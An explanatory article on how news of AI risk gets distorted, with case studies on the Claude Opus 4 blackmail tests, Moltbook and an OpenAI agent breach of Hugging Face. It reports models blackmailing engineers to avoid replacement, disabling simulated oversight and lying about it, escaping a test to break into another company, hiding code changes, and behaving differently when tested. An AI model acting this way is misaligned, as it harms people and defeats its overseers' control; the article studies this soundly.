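# Reporting uncertain AI risk to the public: headlines, incentives and accuracy

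## How news of AI risk reaches the public

AI risk is any harm that artificial intelligence may cause, from fraud and biased decisions today to a future catastrophe. The most extreme kind is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Few people read the research on these risks. Most learn about it from a headline, a newsletter subject line, a social media post or a chatbot's answer. By then, several people, and often software, have rewritten it.

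A report of AI risk is accurate if a typical reader ends up believing what the evidence supports. This is a stricter test than fact-checking, because every word of a headline can be true while most readers still come away believing something false. A story fails the test if it convinces readers of a danger nobody has shown, or if it has so many qualifications that readers conclude there is nothing to worry about. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a paper on academic wording, separates how well the evidence supports a claim from how strongly an author words it and from how widely other researchers accept it. These three often differ, and in an accurate report the strength of the wording has to match the strength of the evidence.

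### One forecast on its way to a reader

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, as part of its recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by the end of it.

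The institute's summary, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, gives the median expert's estimates for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly, the probability is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the probabilities for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%. The 10% is therefore a conditional probability, which applies only if progress is rapid, and its time horizon is 2100.

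Here is how that 10% could travel. Everything below the first row is invented, but each change is an ordinary one.

| Stage | Who writes it | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey report | Researchers | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity; if slow, 2% | |
| Press release | Press officer | Experts see a 10% risk of AI catastrophe this century if progress is rapid | The 2% case; what counts as a catastrophe |
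| Article | Reporter | AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, experts say | The condition |
| Headline | Editor | Experts: 1 in 10 chance that AI wipes us out | The time horizon; a tenth of humanity has become all of it |
| Post or AI summary | Account holder or chatbot | There is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone | The source |

News of AI risk can become misleading without anyone lying, because each writer shortens the previous version and the conditions are the easiest words to cut. Some of the shortening happens at the source. The institute's own heading describes a "roughly 5x increase" in risk from slow to rapid progress, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

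### What each stage rewards

Researchers are rewarded for publications and citations, but publishing takes time, so the AI models in a study can be old by the time it appears. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't represent the whole field. Results become misleading when people repeat them without saying which model was tested and when. If someone reports GPT-4o's score from September 2024 as the score of "large language models", the claim covers systems that nobody tested. Company reports have another weakness, since their writers work for the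 firm that sells the system. Employees' posts reach the public without a reviewer or editor checking them.

Press officers write the next version of a finding, and they want coverage. The best evidence on how they change findings comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 news stories. The study graded causal wording on a scale from "is associated with", through "might increase" and "can increase", to "increases". Among releases about correlational studies, which cannot easily show cause, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When the release overstated the cause, 81% of news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

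Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the analysis on releases from 2014 and 2015 and got nearly the same result for causal claims. The news exaggerated these claims 82% of the time when the release did, and 16% of the time when it did not. Exaggerated health advice was about as common in the news whether or not the release exaggerated it. Neither study was an experiment, so some reporters might have overstated the findings even if the release had not, and applying these percentages to AI news would be a guess. Still, much of the overstatement that people blame on journalists was already in the press release.

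Whether exaggeration increases coverage is less clear. In both British studies, exaggerated releases did not get significantly more coverage, but Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which such releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Caveats were rare in the 2011 British releases, and Sumner and colleagues found no sign that including one reduced coverage.

In October 2026 the University of California, Berkeley issued a press release headed "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The biologist Carl Bergstrom publicly criticised it within days. The science writer Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, admits that the headline delighted her because it was exactly what she wanted to believe. "Erodes" belongs at the top of the wine scale, and only the study's design can show whether such a strong word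 is justified.

Reporters are short of time. Newsrooms have cut staff and expect more stories from the remaining reporters, so science reporters routinely use the content of press releases, often without enough checking, according to *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto describes reporters covering AI companies' announcements and moving on before anyone has asked whether the product worked. Felix Simon, who studies news and AI at Oxford, thinks reporters habitually accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

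Reporters do not always exaggerate research findings. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a computer analysis of 1.1 million pairs of findings from papers and their news coverage. Journalists tended to tone down findings from a paper's abstract, but they overstated those from the limitations section, where researchers put the results they trust least.

Reporters and their editors also decide which risks to cover. The amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important the public thinks it is, an effect called agenda-setting. After a month of stories about voice-cloning scams, for example, readers may rank fraud above job losses. A frame is the aspect of a subject that a writer selects and stresses, which suggests what the problem is and who is responsible. The same chatbot error can become a story about a careless company or a gullible user. Allaham, Kieslich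 and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed coverage in six countries and found that right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to criminals and other malicious users of AI, while left-leaning ones gave it to social, economic and environmental harm. Someone who reads only one kind of outlet could get a lopsided picture of AI risk even if every story is fair.

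Publishers measure a headline's success by its click-through rate, the share of people shown the headline who click on it; 30 clicks from 1,000 readers is 3%. To choose between headlines, an editor can run an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen readers and compares the results. For example, half the visitors see "AI model blackmails engineer in safety test", half see "What this AI did when engineers tried to replace it", and the editor keeps the one that draws more clicks. The click-through rate does not measure what readers come to believe. A headline can also draw clicks by making readers aware of something they do not know, called an information gap, which gives editors a reason to leave out the condition or date that would fill it. Newsletters and feeds add other engagement metrics, such as opens and shares.

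AI summaries are the newest stage in how news reaches the public. According to Reuters Institute figures cited in a European Broadcasting Union press release (EBU, 2025), 7% of people who get news online use AI assistants for it, as do 15% of those under 25. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to news questions. Almost half had at least one significant problem, and a third had serious faults in sourcing.

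Those were 2025 models, but current models can still overstate what a paper shows. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models whether anyone had already studied a set of research questions taken from brand-new papers. The models' answers included 43 claims that an earlier paper had fully or almost fully answered a question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When asked to check the papers separately, the same models rejected 31 of the 34. Since a model can overstate a source in a summary even when it can spot the mistake, it is worth asking it in a second request to check the summary against the full text.

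Chatbots can also hide disagreement. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, a question taken from a large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The same share of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written. Three chatbots are not three separate sources, and someone who gets "about 10%" from each may well come away believing in a consensus that does not exist.

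The beliefs readers end up with are the hardest thing to observe. The usual tool is a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups see different texts before answering the same questions. SciTechDaily's *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) describes one in which political scientists at the University of Zurich gave some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about present harms or benefits, then compared their worries. Such experiments are fairly uncommon. Of the 251 studies of public attitudes to AI reviewed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and 12.4% used survey experiments. An ordinary survey can record that people are worried, but it cannot easily separate the effect of a headline from the effect of everything else they have read.

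### Four kinds of claim

Mint's *AI doomsaying*, an opinion column, lists some recent attention-grabbing stories. In one, AI agents run by OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These stories rest on very different evidence, since the first reports an event and the second reports one person's estimate, though they look like similar news when listed together.

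The Hugging Face story is about an incident, meaning an event that affected real systems or people. The incident began inside a test, but the agents then reached another company's servers, so there was a victim, and investigators could look for records of what happened. The open questions about an incident are usually how bad it was and how often similar incidents occur.

A test result is behaviour that an AI system showed in a constructed scenario. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The experiment shows what those models could do under that instruction, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. A headline such as "AI disables its own controls" makes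 the result sound like an incident in real use. Reports of good behaviour in tests can also understate risk, because models now regularly identify test prompts as tests and may behave differently when they do.

A forecast, like the panel's 10%, gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. If a news report omits the definition or the date, its readers can't check the forecast later. Even a complete forecast is evidence of what the forecasters think, not a measurement of the risk.

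The Anthropic employee's figure is a personal opinion. It looks like a forecast because it has a number and a time horizon, but there is no panel to show how far colleagues disagree. A reporter can establish that the employee said it, what they are in a position to know and what they stand to gain. Such opinions can still be useful, since an insider may have seen evidence that the company has not published. But it would be accurate to write "Anthropic employee believes" here, and inaccurate to write "experts forecast".

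### Why an AI catastrophe is harder to report than a storm

There is no record of past catastrophes caused by AI, so estimates of their probability come from argument and judgment. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood, nature and timing of the most severe scenarios, in which humans lose control of AI, "unusually ambiguous". Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check a few hundred days on which they gave a 30% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 30% of them. Drug researchers can compare side effects in patients who did and did not take the drug.

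The estimates therefore vary far more than those for a storm. In the 2026 panel, the median expert's figures for slow progress by 2030 and rapid progress by 2100 differ by a factor of 125. Answers to expert surveys also vary widely. The researchers' answers that Kauk used have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a reporter could defensibly write either "researchers put the risk at 5%" or "researchers put the risk at 16%".

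Findings about AI risk can go out of date quickly because the systems keep changing, whereas a hurricane obeys the same physics from first sighting to landfall. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. In Iacono's sample, 35 of the 40 studies included a model family that already had a public successor when the study appeared, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a newer model. An old result can overstate or understate the risk, since the successor may have lost a dangerous behavior or gained an ability its predecessor lacked.

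AI developers hold much of the evidence about AI risk and have a stake in what it shows. They keep private much of what they know about a model's training data, safety problems and internal test results. Outsiders can seldom repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Drug makers also have a stake in their results, but regulators can demand the trial data before a drug goes on sale.

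People disagree about whether AI companies have more interest in exaggerating risk or in playing it down. The *Mint* column argues that frightening stories advertise how powerful the products are, just as AI companies seek money from public investors, but it offers no direct evidence of that motive. Bengio and colleagues point to incentives to play risk down, since secrecy about training data can conceal problematic practices and a firm that delays a release for more testing loses ground to competitors. A company could face both pressures at once, so a reporter can't tell just from a source's having an interest whether its claim overstates or understates the risk.

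Allaham and colleagues see independent journalism as part of the remedy, because reporters can look for harms that a company does not want to find. Their examples include the Dutch child benefits scandal and COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts used to predict reoffending. In both cases the system had already been used on real people, whom reporters could find and interview. Reporters have no such people to interview when only the developer can run a model.

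## Checking what the source shows

Reporters who cannot run a model can still read the document behind the story, such as a company's safety report, a paper, a security disclosure or the write-up of a talk. Six questions are worth asking about it, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later ones pointless.

1. Which kind of claim is it? An incident, a test result, a forecast and an opinion each need different evidence. A thought experiment is only an argument about what could happen, with no event behind it.
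2. Who or what acted? A person may have written the words or given the order, and somebody chose the set-up.
3. Under which conditions? Look for the instructions the system had, the tools it could use, the safeguards that were off and the options that the researchers took away.
4. How often? A percentage means little until the reader knows whether it is a share of test runs, models or users.
5. Did anyone outside confirm it? The most useful confirmation comes from someone with their own records. Ten articles that rely on one press release count as one source.
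6. What would make the story false? Name the fact that would sink it, then go and look for that fact.

The last question also applies to dismissals. Someone who calls a story hype is making a claim and should be able to name the evidence that would prove them wrong.

### The Air Force drone

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a two-day defence conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* reported on the talks, including one by Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Willison (2023) quoted the key passage on 1 June. According to the passage, in "one simulated test" an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred option, and when the human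 refused permission, it attacked the human.

No test took place. Willison's post now has an update calling the story a thought experiment. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces a fuller correction, in which Hamilton says "We've never run that experiment" and adds that the Air Force has not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Its headline still reports a killing and confuses the roles, since the operator in Hamilton's story was the human victim.

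A reader could not have got the first check right from the write-up alone, because it used the word "test". But the passage doesn't give the test's date or place, the system's name or the number of runs. A reporter who asked the Air Force for any of these details would probably have learned that nobody could supply them. Lifeboat Foundation's later account, *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, more carefully reports only that Hamilton "seemed to describe" a simulation.

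Hamilton still thinks the outcome is plausible, and he may be right. A system that earns rewards for destroying targets could treat a human veto as an obstacle. "Air Force AI chief warns that a drone could turn on its operator" would have been an accurate headline and would have let readers judge the warning as an argument.

### What the blackmail percentages measure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a long safety report called a system card. In one group of tests, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. They designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

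Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs of the scenario, even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as having the same values. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

*Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentions "a fictional test" in the summary under the headline, but the headline alone suggests that the engineer and the affair were real. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* also leaves the test out of its headline, though the article reports nearly all of the test's conditions, including the lack of other options.

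PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* puts the 84% in its headline without describing the scenario. The headline also says the model "engages in strategic deception" more than any other that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had studied. Apollo had tested an early snapshot, a version saved during training, which was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the finished model, though it believed that model behaved roughly like others already in use. The headline therefore presents results from two different versions of the model as if they came from one.

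Anthropic then ran a similar scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies. In this version, the model's goal of serving American interests conflicted with the company's new direction. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* also gives results for runs without the goal conflict, and for runs with neither the goal conflict nor the threat of replacement.

| Model | Blackmail rate with goal conflict and replacement | With replacement only | With neither |
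|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 0% |

The 96% is a share of runs of one scenario, which the researchers had rewritten repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. It doesn't measure how many users will meet a blackmailing chatbot, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. VentureBeat reported rates "between 65% and 96%" for leading models, but five of the 16 scored below 65%. The selective reporting began partly with Anthropic, whose first chart shows five models that all scored 79% or more. The full chart comes much further down the page.

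The researchers checked whether the models knew they were in a test and were playing along. Over 500 runs, they asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the 107 runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 in which it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the model only playing along, although a model's stated reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour. However, the prompts put the affair and the replacement side by side, which may have nudged models towards using one against the other. Rates in realistic settings could be higher or lower than the published ones.

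The present tense is now wrong as well. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test. The headline "Anthropic fixes blackmail" would still overstate the result, because the company found that training on prompts very like the test can lower the blackmail rate without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Anthropic also describes a further round of simulations in which agents altered records and hid a change to code.

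### Moltbook and the missing authors

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which agents declared humanity obsolete, founded a religion and appeared to invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the evidence that humans were behind much of this.

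Some of that evidence needed no statistics. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. His institute warns that AI could cause human extinction, so he had no obvious reason to play the story down.

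Li's own method uses the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while one whose owner keeps telling it to post should do so less regularly. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Four gaps of four hours give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a score above 1.

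Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous on this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Those 9,838 were fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 agents in the data. Li also traced six viral phenomena, such as the religion and the manifestos, to the agents that first posted about them, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous.

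A 44-hour shutdown let Li check whether irregular posting times indicate human involvement, because owners had to log their agents back in afterwards. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were prompting the irregular agents. But two other possible signs of human involvement, the wording of posts and the profiles of the owners, showed no relation to timing. Unreliable hosting might also cause irregular timing. At most, irregular timing suggests that a person prompted a post, not that they wrote it.

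The story about hostile machines is therefore wrong about who acted, but Li's data are not enough to show that "it was all humans." Thousands of agents were reading and answering each other, though 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. The platform also had real security risks unrelated to machine consciousness. It had left its database unsecured, and researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory found text designed to hijack other agents in 2.6% of the content.

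### The Hugging Face breach

Someone who had learned from Moltbook to distrust stories about AI agents could easily have made the mistake of dismissing the Hugging Face incident.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had broken in. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download, and it had told law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model during an internal test of how well the models could carry out cyberattacks.

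The test conditions matter here too. The test instructed the models to carry out advanced attacks, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and left its usual safeguards off. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to take the answers to the test. OpenAI does not report any instruction to attack Hugging Face.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes readers who called the Hugging Face break-in a marketing stunt. If so, Hugging Face would have had to invent the break-in and report it to law enforcement. The company had its own log of more than 17,000 events and published before OpenAI came forward. Later, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation,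 spent a total of six unpaid days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. Their review left out earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation, so it confirms less than a full audit would.

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins calls the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He does not doubt the breach, and he blames OpenAI for reducing the models' guardrails and failing to watch the models closely enough. A company may gain from advertising how dangerous its product is even when the incident it describes is real.

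Some coverage went wrong in smaller ways. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* describes "two autonomous OpenAI agents", but GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased system are models, and many agents can run on one model at once. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes a researcher saying "the front door was left open". That remark was about accounts on other services, where the models had found exposed credentials. Applying it to the Hugging Face break-in would understate what the agents did.

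It also helps to report each fact about the damage separately. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected, and distinguishes access from modification. The agents got into a small set of code repositories and obtained permission to change them, but Hugging Face says it found no unauthorised change in any software it released. The headline "No software was affected" would leave out the access and the permission to make changes, while "AI gains control of Hugging Face's code" would leave out Hugging Face's finding.

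One event isn't enough to estimate a rate, so the answer to "how often?" has to stay vague. By 28 July, OpenAI's review had found a small number of other cases in which models used exposed credentials, none as severe as this one. The Record's headline, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, passes all these checks because it includes who acted, what happened and who says so.

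### Where exaggeration enters

In the blackmail story, the system card gave the conditions, but headline writers left them out. The error in the drone story was already in the conference write-up, so reporters who copied the write-up faithfully also spread the error. Research on health news has measured how much difference the source makes.

The 2014 study by Sumner and colleagues looked at writing that presents research on animals, cells or simulations as if it applied to people, an error that closely resembles reporting a fictional test as real behaviour. Of the press releases on such research, 36% inflated its relevance to humans. When a release did so, 86% of news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. The exact size of this gap is uncertain because only 48 of these releases led to any news. The gap was smaller for exaggerated health advice, at 58% against 17%.

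In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested verbs that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a study that had only found a correlation. For another, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got a trivial wording change. Press offices could refuse any suggestion.

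The randomly assigned groups differed only a little. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had tried to correct the verbs, and 52% when they had not. Statements about cause appeared in 15% and 10% of stories respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the small differences is that press offices had already become more careful. About 70% of the headlines on the final releases matched the evidence even without the suggested verbs, and 76% did with them. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, also found a fall in overstatement.

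The gaps are much larger when releases are sorted by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% when it did not. This comparison is no longer randomized, so careful releases may have differed in other ways. Neither analysis showed that cautious releases got less coverage. Releases with a statement about cause made the news more often than those without one, 66% against 52%.

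Even when a release had such a statement, four out of five news stories left it out. The trial covered health research, so the figure may not apply to AI companies' announcements. But it is a good reason to put a test's main condition in the same sentence as its result, where it is harder for a hurried editor to cut.

### Verbs that imply a mind

A story can pass every check and still mislead through its choice of verbs. "Wanted", "plotted" and "escaped" describe both what a system did and why, and the evidence for why is usually weaker.

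| Wording | What it implies | What the evidence shows | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude wanted to live | A lasting desire to survive | It threatened blackmail when it faced replacement in a fictional test | Threatened blackmail to stop its replacement |
| Agents plotted against humans | A shared plan to do harm | Hostile posts on Moltbook, with signs of human prompting and little real conversation | Posted hostile manifestos |
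| The models escaped | A captive seeking freedom | They sought internet access to solve a test | Got out of the test environment |
| The models went rogue | A turn against their orders | The test called for cyberattacks, and they attacked a company outside it | Attacked a company outside the test |

Control experiments can show whether a report is justified in saying why a model acted. In Anthropic's scenarios, no model blackmailed anyone once the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement. The threat of replacement alone was enough to make Claude Opus 4 resort to blackmail, so the findings support writing that it acted "to stop its replacement", but not that it "wanted to live". Models also leaked confidential documents in a scenario where they faced no threat, so self-preservation cannot explain everything they did. Anthropic could not tell how much of the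 blackmail came from a drive for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

VentureBeat wrote that the models "deliberately chose harmful actions". The word "deliberately" has some support, because models wrote out their options and acknowledged that blackmail was unethical before going ahead. But written reasoning may not show what produced the behaviour, a weakness that also affected the test of whether Claude believed the scenario was real.

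There is less evidence on how these verbs affect readers. Adams and colleagues relied on earlier research in which readers distinguished "might cause" from "causes", but not consistently from "is associated with". That research covered causal language, not language that implies a mind. In Straight Arrow, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel argues that "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the model. Platformer replies that a lab can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. Neither cites an experiment with readers. A survey experiment could test the effect on blame by showing half of its participants NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* and the other half a version without "gone rogue", then asking everyone who was responsible.

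Removing every verb of purpose would mislead readers in the other direction. "The model produced text about an affair" leaves out that the text was a threat. "A fault at OpenAI exposed Hugging Face data" sounds like a leak, but the agents had searched for a way in and, according to Redwood Research, coordinated on a shared message board. "Threatened", "searched", "coordinated" and "broke into" describe behaviour aimed at a goal without implying that the system has feelings. The sentence should also include what people did, as in "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI ran with its usual safeguards off."

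## Choosing which risk to report and how to frame it

Once a reporter knows what a source shows, someone has to decide whether to run the story and which part to stress. Both decisions affect what readers believe.

Agenda-setting works mainly through repetition. Readers easily recall an issue they see every week, and they tend to treat what they easily recall as important. This can happen even if their opinion of the issue itself doesn't change.

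The framing of a single story can change readers' opinions by changing how much weight they give to things they already believe. Suppose a reader rates AI's effect on medicine at +4 and its effect on jobs at −4. If she weights both equally, her overall view of AI is 0. If an article about layoffs then leads her to give jobs three-quarters of the weight, her overall view becomes 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−4) = −2, even though neither rating has changed. Real articles usually supply new facts as well, and most experiments can't separate the effect of those facts from the effect of the framing.

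A frame also suggests who is responsible. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database that software compiles from news reports, has a November 2026 entry about Australia, where the prime minister was setting up an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI agent broke into a health department website in June. A reporter could make this a story about government computer security, a company that lost control of its agent, or a prime minister taking action. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the views of the researchers Johnson and Verdicchio, who worry that debates about AI risk mistake human decisions for the machine's autonomy. They propose counting the people who build and run an AI system as part of the system. Their proposal would favour the story about the company, as long as it also explained what OpenAI had done.

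### Which risks make the news

The OECD's monitor listed about 16,379 incidents and hazards in mid-July 2026 and about 18,935 by 10 November, an increase of roughly 650 a month. For 2025, Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives an average of about 330 incident reports a month. The two figures may not count quite the same things, and some of the recent additions could be older cases. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database, a different collection of press reports, rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

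The headline "AI incidents double in a year" could mislead readers. More people are using AI and more reporters are covering it, so the number of reported incidents would probably rise even if no system had become more dangerous. The OECD notes on the monitor's front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because a surge in product announcements would also lower that share.

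The monitor's total also includes events that have not caused harm. The monitor uses AI to label each event as an incident if AI has led to harm, or as a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. The entries for 10 November include a deepfake shopping scam, which is labelled an incident. They also include a German official's forecast of job losses and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre parts, which are both labelled hazards. A reporter would therefore be wrong to write that the OECD had recorded "almost 19,000 AI incidents".

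These databases can't show which harms are most common, because their contents depend on what people chose to report and collect. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the events it records are probably only a subset of those that occur. An AI Incident Database (2026) roundup for May to July includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo, added after one of the database's editors noticed reports of manipulated media around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. The roundup warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

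Media attention also shifts between subjects. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. The share of coverage grows for some themes, shrinks for others, and rises and falls for the rest. Because these are shares of total coverage, a theme's share can shrink even while the number of stories about it rises.

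Allaham and colleagues used a language model to identify the harms described in 12,385 articles, published by newspapers and websites between January 2022 and October 2024, and sort them into seven categories. Misuse by criminals and other malicious actors was the most common category in Australia, Britain, India and Israel. Social, economic and environmental harm was the most common in the United States, with 37.3% of articles, and in South Africa, with 44.6%. Overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency came last, with at most 10.8% of articles in any country.

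Existential risk did not dominate this coverage. It falls mostly under safety failures and dangerous capabilities, a category that appeared in 20% of American articles and also includes chatbots whose guardrails break easily. Within this category, right-biased American outlets tended to cover extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones tended to cover unreliable products.

Right-biased and left-biased outlets also covered different stories that the researchers counted as the same risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9% of those from left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets complained, for example, that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-biased ones reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. The percentages alone could therefore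 give the mistaken impression that right-wing readers were hearing more about racial discrimination against minorities.

The sample leaves out paywalled newspapers, and right-biased outlets supplied only about 460 of the American articles. It also ends before the agent break-ins of 2026. Still, an editor could use the same method to sort the outlet's last hundred AI stories into the seven categories and see which are nearly empty. Nobody knows how large each risk is, so editors can't make coverage exactly proportional to risk, but leaving a category empty should at least be a deliberate choice.

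### How far a frame moves opinion

Short frames do little to change support for AI. In one American experiment, 58% of people who read no frame supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence about how AI could improve lives and 55% of those who read that it brings dangers and could spell the end of humanity.

Full articles have larger effects. In another experiment, in May 2024, Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a definition. Participants rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, education, public safety and quality of life on a seven-point scale. The benefits article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the risks article lowered it by 0.80. The risks article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the benefits article did not detectably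 reduce that support.

The risks article was about one technology, but it apparently also made readers think a little less well of science in general, which a reporter might not want. They became slightly more inclined (by 0.22 points) to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of an ordinary article. The researchers excluded anyone in the article groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the page, but this filter couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article. The results therefore describe people who read the text, and outside the study many people who open an article don't read it. Each article also combined several arguments, so the results don't show which ones mattered.

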